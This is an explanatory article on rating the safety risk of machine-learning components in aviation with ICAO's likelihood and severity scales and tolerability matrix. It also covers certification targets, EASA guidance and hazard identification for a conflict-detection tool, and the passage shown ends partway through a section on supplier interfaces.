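# Rating the Safety Risk of Machine-Learning Components in Aviation with ICAO's Likelihood and Severity Scales and Tolerability Matrix

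## The ICAO method: hazards, two scales and a coloured matrix

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards for civil aviation. Its 193 member states carry those standards into the national laws that govern airlines, airports, air traffic services and manufacturers. One set of standards, Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, covers safety management, in which an organisation looks for what could go wrong in its own operation, judges how serious that would be, and acts before there is an accident. The usual tool for judging the risk is a matrix. A team rates how likely an unwanted outcome is on a scale from 1 to 5 and how bad it would be on a scale from A to E, then finds the cell where the two ratings meet. A green cell means the risk is acceptable, a yellow cell means it is tolerable, and a red cell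 means it is intolerable.

ICAO illustrates the method with crosswinds, contaminated runways and neglected maintenance, but it applies to any kind of hazard. An airline changes its operation when it gives its pilots a machine-learning image detector, as does an air traffic service when it gives its controllers a trained advisory tool. Annex 19 requires both to identify such changes and manage the safety risks that may arise from them. Certification of aircraft equipment is a parallel process with separate rules. The organisation uses the matrix to decide whether to put the component into service and on what conditions.

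### What is binding and what is an example

Annex 19 contains Standards, which use the word "shall", and Recommended Practices, which use "should". States undertake to conform to Standards, and a state that does not must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the Convention. States undertake only to try to conform to Recommended Practices. Neither the notes in the Annex nor ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859, 2018) is binding. The notes give information, and the manual explains how a state or a company might meet the Annex.

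The matrix belongs wholly to that outer layer. Annex 19 covers the rating of risk in one sentence of Appendix 2, which requires the organisation to maintain a process for analysing, assessing and controlling the safety risks that its hazards bring. That sentence doesn't mention scales, letters or colours. The scales and the matrix come from the manual, where ICAO marks them as examples and asks each organisation to adapt them to its own needs and complexity. An airline with a six-by-six matrix and its own definitions can be just as compliant as one that uses ICAO's. Its national authority must still find the whole safety management system acceptable, and ICAO advises the airline and the authority to agree on a methodology.

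Some organisations do not adapt the example tables. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide to the matrix by ICAO's Safety Management Panel, reports that inspectors commonly find definitions copied from another organisation without regard to context, often because the same consultant sold a standard matrix to several clients. The example tables therefore probably have more influence in practice than their legal status suggests.

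The rating takes place within a safety management system, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. States must require one from airlines and helicopter operators in international commercial transport, the maintenance organisations that serve them, the designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers, air traffic service providers, certified aerodromes, and training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of flying. ICAO's letter to member states on the latest changes, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), adds certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, the maintenance organisations that serve them, and certified heliports. ICAO now also recommends that states periodically review whether to include other sectors, and mentions ground handling as a candidate.

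The list includes the airline or air traffic service that buys a machine-learning model, but not a company that only trains and sells one. The amended Annex requires the buyer to look for hazards both within its own organisation and at its interfaces with others.

ICAO's governing Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025. The amendment took effect on 4 November 2025 and became applicable on 26 November 2026. States had until a month before the applicability date to declare any remaining differences in their national rules. ICAO expects service providers to need one to two years for most of the updating and two to five years for the new arrangements on measuring safety performance, so practice will lag behind the applicability date.

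ICAO planned a fifth edition of the manual for the last quarter of 2025, to go with the amendment to the Annex, but in late November 2026 its page for the manual still showed the fourth edition, from 2018. ICAO's list of guidance material also offers the fourth edition for download, alongside a new companion volume on safety data. The 2018 scales and matrix are therefore still current, though a fifth edition could change them.

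### From the system to its consequences

The first step is to describe what the system includes, how it operates, and where it interacts with other systems and organisations. The manual recommended this description, and Amendment 2 requires it for every safety management system on the list.

Next the team looks for hazards. Annex 19 defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. Organisations find some hazards by investigating incidents and others before an incident happens, through flight data, audits and above all voluntary reports from staff. The Annex requires them to use both methods. ICAO suggests looking at, among other things, the design of equipment and tasks, the limits of human performance, procedures, communication, the working environment, and the interface between human and machine. ICAO concedes that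 nobody can list every conceivable hazard. The duty covers foreseeable hazards, meaning those that lead to the kind of occurrence any reasonable person could have expected in the circumstances.

The ICAO method rates the consequences of a hazard rather than the hazard itself. ICAO gives the example of a fifteen-knot wind. If it blows straight down the runway, it improves take-off and landing performance and need not be a hazard. If it blows across the runway, it is a hazard with several possible consequences: the aircraft may become unstable, the pilot may lose lateral control, and the aircraft may run off the side of the runway and have an accident. A single hazard can have many consequences, from a busier cockpit or uncomfortable passengers to loss of life.

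People confuse hazards with consequences often enough that ICAO warns about it in both the manual and the 2023 guide. The boundary depends on the point of view. ICAO notes that an in-flight engine shutdown may be a hazard for a pilot or a maintenance organisation and also count as a consequence. Annex 19 defines safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of the consequences of a hazard. The team therefore rates each consequence of the crosswind separately, and the runway excursion and the heavier workload may well land in cells of different colours.

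### The two scales

ICAO rates likelihood first and severity second. Either order gives the same cell in the matrix, but starting with severity has some merit because the team must then decide which consequence it is rating before it estimates how often that consequence will occur.

| Severity | Name | What the consequence amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or equipment; multiple deaths |
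| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or distress or workload so heavy that staff may not do their tasks accurately or fully; serious injury; major damage to equipment |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or conditions that leave staff less able to cope; a serious incident; injuries |
| D | Minor | Nuisance, operating limitations, use of emergency procedures, a minor incident |
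| E | Negligible | Little of any consequence |

Levels B and C cover more than damage to equipment. A display that overloads a controller can be hazardous in ICAO's sense even if no aircraft is damaged, which matters for any tool whose only output is advice to a person. The example table has no obvious place for a single death, because level A covers multiple deaths and level B covers serious injury. One of the customised scales in the 2023 guide fills this gap with a second-highest level for a single death or multiple major injuries.

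ICAO defines severity as the harm that one might reasonably expect, but it also asks the team to take the worst foreseeable situation into account, which calls for a slightly more pessimistic rating. The checklist at the end of its 2023 guide leaves the choice to the organisation. Inspectors ask whether it works from the worst scenario, the most credible one or, where something has already happened, the actual outcome. If the organisation has not settled this, different teams will assign different severity letters.

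The likelihood scale, which ICAO also calls probability, pairs a forecast with a track record at every level except the lowest.

| Likelihood | Name | Forecast | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Frequent | Likely, many times over | Has occurred frequently |
| 4 | Occasional | Likely, now and then | Has occurred infrequently |
| 3 | Remote | Unlikely but possible | Has occurred rarely |
| 2 | Improbable | Very unlikely | Not known to have occurred |
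| 1 | Extremely improbable | Almost inconceivable | No wording |

To help a team choose a likelihood level, ICAO suggests asking whether something similar has happened before, whether other equipment of the same type might have the same trouble, how many people follow the procedure, and for what share of the operation the equipment is in use. The last two questions are about exposure, which affects how often a fault occurs. A fault that occurs once in ten thousand uses will be rare at a small operator that uses the tool twice a day, but will occur weekly at a large airline that uses it on every approach.

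The likelihood levels are defined in words, without numbers. An organisation may add numbers if it has the data, and the resulting scales differ enormously. One scale in ICAO's 2023 guide has seven levels, with typical rates ranging from one occurrence in 140 flights at the highest level to one in 50 million at the lowest. Another has five levels, and its lowest, "rare", covers any probability below 5 per cent. The lowest likelihood rating therefore means very little unless the reader knows which scale was used.

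### Reading the cell

The two ratings together form the risk index, such as 4B, which identifies one of the matrix's 25 cells. The organisation then looks up the tolerability assigned to that cell. ICAO's example matrix classifies the cells as follows.

| Verdict | Cells | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable (red) | 5A, 5B, 5C, 4A, 4B, 3A | Mitigate at once or stop the activity |
| Tolerable (yellow) | 5D, 5E, 4C, 4D, 4E, 3B, 3C, 3D, 2A, 2B, 2C, 1A | Bearable on the strength of the mitigation; management may have to decide |
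| Acceptable (green) | 3E, 2D, 2E, 1B, 1C, 1D, 1E | No further mitigation |

The 2023 guide's copy of this table misprints two of the red cells as "AA" and "AB"; they are 4A and 4B in the manual.

Catastrophic is the only severity with no green cell in the matrix. Even a catastrophic outcome that is almost inconceivable gets 1A, which is yellow. Anyone introducing a new component can therefore move a catastrophic outcome into the green only by making the outcome itself less severe, however much evidence they gather that it is unlikely.

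No risk with a likelihood of 4 or 5 is green either, however minor the outcome. A frequent nuisance (5E) has the same colour as a hazardous outcome that has occurred rarely (3B). ICAO lists this among several known weaknesses of such matrices.

In ICAO's vocabulary, "tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". An acceptable (green) risk needs no further mitigation, though the organisation may still have to monitor it. Under the 2023 guide, the organisation refuses a tolerable (yellow) risk unless senior management accepts it after a cost-benefit analysis. If a risk stays yellow after mitigation, the organisation should ask whether it is as low as reasonably practicable.

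In a note under the manual's matrix, ICAO advises that whoever decides on tolerability should consider the quality and reliability of the data behind the hazard identification and the likelihood rating. Two risks may both be rated 2C, one based on years of recorded flights and the other on a twenty-minute meeting. ICAO plainly does not want organisations to treat them alike, but it gives no rule for how far the thin evidence should count against the second, and the index does not show the difference in evidence.

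### Mitigating, rating again, recording

The team must act on a risk in a red cell and usually acts on one in a yellow cell. ICAO sorts mitigations into three kinds: avoiding the risk by dropping the activity, reducing it by doing the activity less often or limiting the damage, and segregating the effects, which includes building in redundancy. Lowering the likelihood is easier and more common than lowering the severity.

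Before adopting a mitigation, the organisation should ask what it costs, whether the people who must apply it will accept it, how long it will last, and whether it creates new hazards. ICAO's example of a mitigation that created a new hazard is the reinforced cockpit door, which airlines installed to keep out intruders after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2015 such a door kept the captain out while the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight flew the aircraft into a mountain.

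The team then rates the consequence again with the mitigation in place, which gives the residual risk. The team must not count a mitigation until it is complete, but inspectors often find that organisations have broken this rule. If the mitigation is a six-month programme to train pilots, the likelihood rating stays the same until the last pilot has taken the course.

The last step is to record the assessment. A typical register lists the hazard, its possible consequences, the ratings, the date, who identified the hazard and what the organisation has done about it. ICAO also wants the assumptions behind the two ratings recorded. If an incident later shows that something thought improbable was not, people will need this record to find out which assumption failed. Because assumptions can fail, the organisation also keeps checking whether its mitigations work under real conditions, and revisits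 the ratings when they do not.

### ICAO's own example: aircraft back from storage

ICAO applies the method to an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. An airline parks its aircraft without knowing for how long, and does not apply the manufacturer's instructions for long-term storage. The aircraft stay parked for more than six months. Meanwhile, the airline has furloughed many of the people who track the fleet's airworthiness. Traffic is now returning, and the airline wants to fly the aircraft again.

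The hazard is the unknown airworthiness of the aircraft. Staff have overlooked critical maintenance tasks, and work is incomplete on airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders from the authority to inspect or repair. Some parts are past their permitted life, and the software that tracks all this is out of date. ICAO reasons that the severity could be hazardous and that malfunctions on the first flight are very likely. It rates the case 4B, which is red.

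That very high probability is for malfunctions, whereas the 4 should rate the likelihood of the hazardous outcome that a malfunction might cause. ICAO does not show how it got from one to the other, and it says that the index is not based on data. The error does not affect the result here, because 5B would also be red. The aircraft could not legally have flown anyway, because no organisation may operate an aircraft that it knows to be unairworthy.

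The airline then keeps the aircraft out of service until it fully knows their condition and has done all the critical work that is due. To do this, it brings in competent staff and updates the software, or it leases an airworthy aircraft instead. ICAO adds further measures and notes for most of them whether they should lower the likelihood, the severity or both. Starting with the aircraft that were stored properly lowers the likelihood and lets staff gain experience before they work on those in worse condition. A minimum inspection programme for every aircraft, whatever its storage history, lowers both ratings, as does a test flight before any commercial flight. Technical support from the manufacturer should lower the severity.

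The final ratings appear only in the sample risk register at the back of the guide, which starts the same case from a different cell. ICAO rates it there as occasional and major (4C), which is yellow. Once the airline has contacted the manufacturer and applied a return-to-service programme approved by the authority, the index falls to 3D, still yellow. The test flight lowers it to 2D, which is green.

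ICAO does not explain why the severity is B in the text and C in the register. The milder rating may be because the register credits the airline with partly following the storage procedures. It is hard to tell, because ICAO wrote "None" in the incident sequence column, where the consequence should be, so the ratings don't refer to a definite outcome. The later fall in severity from major to minor is also harder to understand than the fall in likelihood. Inspections and test flights make a failure rarer, but it is not obvious why a failure they don't prevent should do less harm, unless ICAO's reasoning is that a crew can handle a single remaining defect more easily than several at once.

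At 4B the airline must act immediately or keep the aircraft on the ground. If the risk had been rated 4C, a manager could have accepted it under the matrix alone and let the aircraft fly.

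## The machine-learning component and the three ratings applied to it

The risk from ICAO's parked aircraft came from parts that had aged unnoticed, whereas a trained model's errors are present on its first day in service and return whenever the same input does. If the component is certified, it also reaches the airline or air traffic service with ratings from its manufacturer that use some of the same words as ICAO, such as "minor" and "catastrophic". An operator who copies these ratings into the ICAO matrix can easily choose the wrong cell.

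### The model and the component around it

A trained model is a mathematical function that a learning algorithm builds from examples. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes it as f: X → Y, where X is the set of inputs the model may receive and Y is the set of responses it can give. For an image detector, X might be every picture that a camera on the aircraft's nose could take, and Y might be just "sign" and "no sign". The algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines how pictures map to responses, by adjusting the function until it reproduces the training examples well enough. The developers then test whether the function generalises, that is, whether it also responds correctly to inputs outside those examples.

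The developers must say what X contains. This description, called the operational design domain, gives the conditions and inputs for which they intend the component to work, such as a range of daylight or a type of airport sign.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), uses the term "AI/ML constituent" for a bounded collection of hardware and software that supports one function. The collection includes at least one item containing a trained model, along with any conventional processing needed before and after the model. Pai's "machine learnt component" is practically the same thing, and he treats it as a single part of the aircraft system when he assigns safety requirements.

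The distinction between the model and the component affects the performance figures. If the processing after the model raises an alert only when the model detects a sign in several pictures in a row, a single false detection has no effect in the cockpit. EASA expects that such processing will usually improve on the model's own performance. The operator has to rate the component, but a developer's accuracy figure often describes only the model.

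Models in aviation are normally static, meaning they do not change after training. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, report that neither Europe nor the United States permits a model to learn during flight. An aircraft may collect new data on each trip, but developers can use it only in a new version, which then needs recertification.

### Same input, same error

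When a relay sticks, an identical relay probably still works, so a mechanic can fix the fault with a spare. Engineers call this kind of failure random, and they can estimate its rate from the history of many relays. A wrong output from a static model is a systematic failure. If the model outputs "no sign" for a picture of a half-hidden sign, it will do so for the identical picture every time, on every aircraft with the same version. Restarting the unit or replacing it with another copy does not correct the error.

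Redundancy is less effective for the same reason. Aircraft designers often duplicate a function so that one unit can take over from another, and EASA warns applicants who do this with machine learning to check that the units' errors are uncorrelated. Two copies of the same static model make exactly the same mistakes when they receive the same picture.

In practice, a camera almost never delivers the same picture twice. The aircraft moves and the light changes, so the model may find the sign in one frame after missing it in the frame before. This variation looks random to a pilot, and it is random in the sense that chance determines which inputs the model receives, though not how it responds to them. On this basis, Pai defines a model's failure probability as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs occur as they do in use. The component's ordinary electronics can also break at random,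 so its total failure rate has to cover both sources.

People in the industry sometimes confuse these ideas. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems on the page of its AI working group, *WG-114*, as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Strictly speaking, that is wrong for a static model. The phrase probably refers to the fact that nobody can tell from the requirements alone how the model will respond to a new picture.

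Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI, and one of them asked whether it made sense to certify in advance a system whose behaviour evolves by design. The objection is strong against a model that learns in service, but it doesn't apply to a static model until someone retrains it. Retraining produces a different function, and another interviewee pointed out that each round can create hazards that earlier versions did not have.

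### Where aviation uses these components

Most current uses of AI in aviation are on the ground. Singapore, Thailand and three co-sponsoring states told ICAO in *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025) that organisations already use AI to find errors in flight plans, schedule crews and allocate gates, and that air traffic services use it to forecast demand, detect conflicts and spot anomalies. Hayes and Skogstad write that Europe and the United States restrict AI to systems that are not safety-critical. The two accounts are consistent if conflict detection means a planning aid and controllers still separate the aircraft themselves.

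For a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed assistance to pilots and controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance as uses that industry was already exploring. EASA sorts all such uses by how far the person remains in charge.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Background data analysis |
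| 1 | A person decides, with information or options from the system | Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot; predicting climb rates for a controller |
| 2 | The system may decide and act, while a person oversees everything and can override it | Continuing a landing or going around; a virtual co-pilot |
| 3 | The system acts with limited human intervention or none | A drone fleet with one remote supervisor |

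Level 1 components are advisory. Components at Levels 2 and 3 can affect the flight directly, but most examples are still plans or demonstrations. For example, EASA worked with Boeing on an automatic taxi system as one of its use cases. Even the newest cockpit products tend to be advisory. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, one finalist in a September 2026 EASA competition was a system that helps crews compare options in an unusual situation. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that the pilot still makes the decision.

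One component can serve both kinds of use. For example, the no-entry sign detector that Pai analyses can warn the crew or trigger the brakes.

Other tools play no part in controlling the aircraft but still affect safety, such as those that look for damage in X-ray images of parts or for debris on a runway. The risk depends on how people use a tool's output, so the label "advisory" alone does not establish it. For example, an inspector will catch a crack that an X-ray tool missed only by re-examining every image, not just the ones it flagged. Under EASA's approach, a tool may need no formal qualification if people verify its output fully and independently. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk.

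### A probability target for each severity

A manufacturer who seeks certification for aircraft equipment begins with failure conditions. These are states of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures, that can harm it or the people on board. The manufacturer classifies each by its worst credible effect. The classification then fixes two further ratings: a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest average probability that the regulator will allow, and a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development must be. For large aeroplanes the usual values are these:

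| Severity of the failure condition | Safety objective, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to calculate the average probability per flight hour in its advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*. In August 2024, its final rule *System Safety Assessments* standardised the safety assessment criteria across the systems of transport aeroplanes.

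As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains it, the catastrophic figure comes from dividing an overall accident limit among failure conditions. All the systems of an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that limit, or one accident in a billion hours. The count of 100 is an assumption, so the target is a convention with a rationale, not a measured threshold of safety.

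### Why ordinary software has a level and no number

Manufacturers apply the probability targets to hardware and use the assurance level for software. Pai notes that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

Software doesn't wear out. An error in a program gives the wrong result whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. In principle one could calculate how often that happens, but nobody knows where the remaining errors are, since a developer who knew would remove them. Regulators therefore concentrate on how software is developed. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires activities that find and correct mistakes in design, coding and testing, with more activities required at higher levels. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), from the US trade body AIA, describes level A as the level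 for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. It also describes a parallel standard for air traffic ground systems, with levels numbered from 1.

EASA explains that when engineers calculate the probability that a digital function fails, they count the reliability of its inputs and of the hardware that runs the code, but not of the code itself. They accept that the code may contain errors, but that a sufficiently rigorous process has reduced the risk of a serious one to an adequate level of confidence.

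### Why machine learning is to have both

By that reasoning, a static model should get no number either, because its errors are as systematic as those of a conventional program. Regulators treat it differently for two reasons.

When a conventional program misbehaves, it contains a mistake that someone could have found and corrected. A trained model can give wrong responses even when every developer has followed the process, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine the right response to every possible input. Some rate of error is normal, and evidence that developers followed the process cannot by itself show whether that rate is low enough for the model's use.

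Developers can also estimate the error rate, which they cannot do for undiscovered bugs. They routinely test a model on examples not used in training and count the errors. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants applicants to choose performance measures that give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. One method it suggests is to take the error on the development data and add the generalisation gap, an allowance for how much worse the model may perform on new data. The applicant then works out how processing after the model changes the result.

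EASA acknowledges that the estimate is an average over all inputs, so a model can meet its target overall and still perform badly in some conditions, such as fog. It asks applicants to look for regions of the operational design domain where errors cluster and to address them separately. In a footnote, it also says that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

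The assurance level is still needed because a measured error rate depends on the test data. If the test pictures all come from sunny airports, or are labelled carelessly, the rate may be precise but not reflect how the component performs in service. EASA has therefore extended development assurance to include "learning assurance", which covers data selection and labelling, training, and verification of the trained model.

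Pai expects regulators to make both ratings mandatory for machine-learning components. He points out that current guidance does not explain how to derive a performance requirement for the model from a safety objective for the aircraft. For example, an applicant might know that a failure is allowed at most once in 1,000 flight hours, but not what share of signs the detector is allowed to miss.

Under Issue 2, EASA will at first accept components trained on labelled examples only if they contain nothing that needs level A or B. It will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Applicants also may not follow the common practice in aircraft design of using a well-protected architecture to justify a lower level for an individual part. These limits currently exclude anything whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

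### Three ratings, two organisations

The ICAO risk index is the odd one out of the three, because the organisation that operates the component assigns it.

| Rating | Who assigns it | When | For what decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO risk index, such as 3C | The airline, air traffic service or other operating organisation | Before the change, and again after mitigations or new evidence | Whether to use the component, and on what conditions |
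| Quantitative safety objective, such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | The manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | During design | Whether the system fails rarely enough |
| Development assurance level, such as C | The manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | During design | How rigorously to develop and check the component |

The letters are easy to confuse because both schemes run from A for catastrophic to D for minor. The C in the index 3C describes how much harm one consequence would do, while the C in "level C" sets how much work the developers must do. A level C component may well have consequences that an airline rates B or D, depending on how its crews use it.

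The two organisations also classify different things. The airline rates consequences, whereas the manufacturer classifies failure conditions, which Pai equates with what other safety-critical fields call hazards. An airline that adopts the manufacturer's "minor" classification for the loss of an alert skips the step of asking what that loss could lead to in its own operation.

"Extremely improbable" can also be misread. It means roughly one in a billion per flight hour in the European certification text that the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces, but in ICAO's example table it is the name of likelihood 1 and has no numerical probability.

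A failure condition can meet its certification objective and still be rated yellow on ICAO's matrix. Suppose an airline's fleet flies 100,000 hours a year. A minor failure condition that just meets its objective of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour will occur about 100 times a year. The manufacturer has done everything that certification requires. But if the airline rates the slight extra workload as a consequence in its own right, it would have to call it frequent and minor, which is 5D, a yellow cell. A catastrophic failure condition at its limit would occur in the same fleet about once in 10,000 years, and its cell, 1A, is also yellow.

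Air traffic services in the European Union must also assess the safety of changes to their own systems against set criteria and take the uncertainty of the assessment into account, so they do some of the work that a manufacturer does for an aircraft. Airlines, maintenance organisations and aerodromes have no comparable European guidance for the initial assessment of an AI system. EASA intends to develop an AI-specific risk assessment process for them through its rule-making. Until it does, they rely mainly on their general safety management, usually with some version of the ICAO matrix.

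### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (systems that work from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3.

The binding rules will come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It is the first part of a two-stage proposal, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported, and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb, by September EASA had published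 neither its responses nor the second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, have worked together on AI since 2019 and are writing a joint standard, ED-324 (EUROCAE) or ARP6983 (SAE), for developing and assuring aeronautical systems with machine learning. In August 2025 the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and plans to publish the supporting information and use cases in June 2027. AIA complained in 2024 that the work left out deliberate attacks on models, such as tampering with training data. EUROCAE is now drafting a separate report on information security.

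The FAA has a plan, its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, but not a set of requirements. According to AIA's description of the draft, the FAA would at first allow AI only in low-risk applications and wanted designs that protect against its failure. At ICAO in July 2025, Brazil cited Version I of the roadmap to support the point that existing assurance methods are not ready for systems that keep learning in operation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

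The subject came up at ICAO's 42nd Assembly in 2025. Singapore and its partners wanted ICAO to survey current uses, have its expert panels study the implications, and begin a circular or manual on AI in safety-critical fields. Brazil's *Establishment of a Study Group on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) proposed a group under the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, to examine safety and certification.

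The Assembly endorsed a task force on AI, but its job is to develop strategies for aviation security, according to ICAO's press release of 3 October 2025, which AeroMorning republished as *ICAO enhances global aviation safety and security framework* (2025). ICAO uses "security" to mean protection against deliberate acts such as hijacking and sabotage, which is a different field from safety management under Annex 19. The release mentions neither Brazil's study group nor a manual on AI.

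ICAO does not appear to have issued any likelihood or severity scale specific to AI. The scales in the 2018 manual are general, and in July 2025 five states were asking ICAO to start work on basic AI guidance.

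## Hazard: what to list when nothing has broken

Before a team can use ICAO's scales, it has to list a hazard in its risk register. This is easy when the hazard is a contaminated runway or an overdue part. It is harder for a trained model, because a static model can give a wrong answer while working exactly as it did when it passed its tests.

In upper airspace under radar, controllers commonly keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose an air traffic service buys a tool that reads radar tracks and flight plans, predicts which pairs of aircraft will come closer than that within ten minutes, and suggests an instruction, such as a climb or a turn, to prevent it. The controller can accept, change or ignore the suggestion. In some traffic situations the suggestion will be wrong.

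### One error, three possible entries

ICAO and the Safety Management System and Safety Culture Working Group's *Guidance on Hazard Identification* (2009) both describe a hazard as a dormant potential for harm. The *Guidance* gives wrong runway markings as an example. The paint has not failed, and it does no harm until a pilot follows it. A static model's errors likewise exist before the traffic that triggers them arrives. "The tool gives unsafe suggestions in some traffic situations" is therefore a reasonable hazard to list, and a loss of separation is one of its consequences.

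Two other entries are almost as easy to defend. One team member might list a training set with few military flights as the hazard and the wrong suggestion as its consequence. Another might list a controller working from misleading information as the hazard, which makes the model's error one of several causes, along with a delayed radar track. Each link in the chain results from the one before, as in ICAO's crosswind example.

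The choice of hazard changes what the team rates. Suppose the tool makes 10,000 suggestions a month and one in 1,000 is wrong, or ten a month. If controllers reject 99 per cent of the wrong suggestions, they accept one about every ten months. If one in ten of those accepted leads to a loss of separation, a loss of separation occurs about once every eight years. These figures are invented, but they are enough to fill in the matrix.

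| What the team rates | Likelihood | Severity | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong suggestion itself | Ten a month: frequent | Nuisance: minor | 5D, yellow |
| The loss of separation | Once in eight years: remote | Serious incident: major | 3C, yellow |
| The frequency of the suggestion with the severity of the loss of separation | Ten a month: frequent | Serious incident: major | 5C, red |

The last row repeats the mistake ICAO made when it rated the parked aircraft. The other two rows are both yellow, but they lead to different work. A team that sees only 5D will try to make the tool less of a nuisance, perhaps by hiding doubtful suggestions, while a team that sees 3C will want to protect the controller's check, which stops 99 of every 100 errors. It is safer to follow the chain of events until it reaches an aircraft or a person and to rate the outcome there.

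A worksheet from Singapore's civil aviation authority, which ICAO offers on its website, makes this mistake harder to make. Each sheet covers a single chain from a hazard through a "top event", the moment at which control is lost, to one consequence. The worksheet doesn't define what to list as the hazard, and the profession has not fully agreed on that either. ICAO printed two definitions of "hazard" in a taxonomy of hazards because the groups concerned had not yet agreed on one.

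### Where a trained component's hazards come from

EASA's concept paper *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists some of the main difficulties with learned components: incorrect or unrepresentative data, particular sources of uncertainty, a lack of robustness, unintended behaviour, and limited human understanding of how the model works. An air traffic service has to translate these into specific conditions that could occur in its own control room.

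The most obvious hazard comes from traffic outside the conflict tool's operational design domain. If the developers designed the tool for airliners flying alone, a formation of military jets is outside the domain. A sector with 40 aircraft is also outside it when the stated limit is 25, which could happen on any afternoon when thunderstorms close the neighbouring routes. Unless someone has built in a check, the tool will keep producing suggestions that look like all the others. The hazard is best written as the tool's continued use outside its domain, because the service can act on that.

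Rare situations inside the domain are harder to notice. An airliner that loses cabin pressure descends as fast as it safely can, through levels where other aircraft are flying. The aircraft and the airspace are both within the stated limits, but a year of recorded traffic may contain only a handful of such descents. A model trained on ordinary descents may predict that the aircraft will level off at the altitude in its flight plan. This error will barely change the tool's average accuracy.

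Other hazards come from the training data. Developers of a conflict tool might use controllers' past instructions as examples of correct solutions. Some of those instructions were poor and the controller corrected them a minute later, but they would still be labelled correct. If the recordings come from 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic, the data would include few crowded sectors, even if every label were right.

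An accurate model can become hazardous when its surroundings change. Suppose the service moves a sector boundary, but the tool keeps suggesting turns that suited the old layout and now send aircraft into a neighbouring sector without coordination. A team that looks for hazards only when equipment changes will miss this one, because the software hasn't changed.

Many tools display a confidence score beside each suggestion. The score typically compares the model's possible answers with one another. It does not measure whether the traffic resembles the training data, so it can be high even when the traffic is unlike any in that data. A wrong suggestion marked 97 per cent is a separate hazard, because the controller is more likely to skip the check when the score is high.

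Staff can also come to use the tool in ways its designers did not intend, so the hazard list should include both over-reliance and disuse. Controllers may start accepting the tool's suggestions without checking them after months of good ones. They may also stop using it after a bad week, which is harmful if the service has already assigned more aircraft to each controller on the assumption that the tool would help. The severity rating should cover how much harm reliance can do, which depends on the task.

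Suppliers introduce further hazards when they change the model or the data it receives. A new version of the model may be better on average but worse at one type of crossing that is common in this sector. If the firm that processes the radar data starts smoothing the tracks more heavily, aircraft will appear to begin their turns later than they do, and the tool will receive inputs that differ slightly from those it was trained on.

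Hazards are much harder to list for a language model. Suppose the service extends the tool to read plain-language notices about closed airspace and answer controllers' typed questions. The input can then be any text, so nobody can define its limits as a range of altitudes or speeds. A notice might lift a restriction "except" between certain hours, and the model's summary might omit the exception. The answers are open-ended too, so they can include a waypoint that does not exist. EASA places large language models in its category of hybrid AI, but Issue 2 does not yet cover that category.

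### The boundary with the supplier

Several of these hazards arise where organisations interact. In Amendment 2, ICAO added "internal and external interfaces" to the Standard on finding hazards, and the system description must now identify the relevant interfaces. An air traffic service that examines only its own control room no longer meets the Standard.

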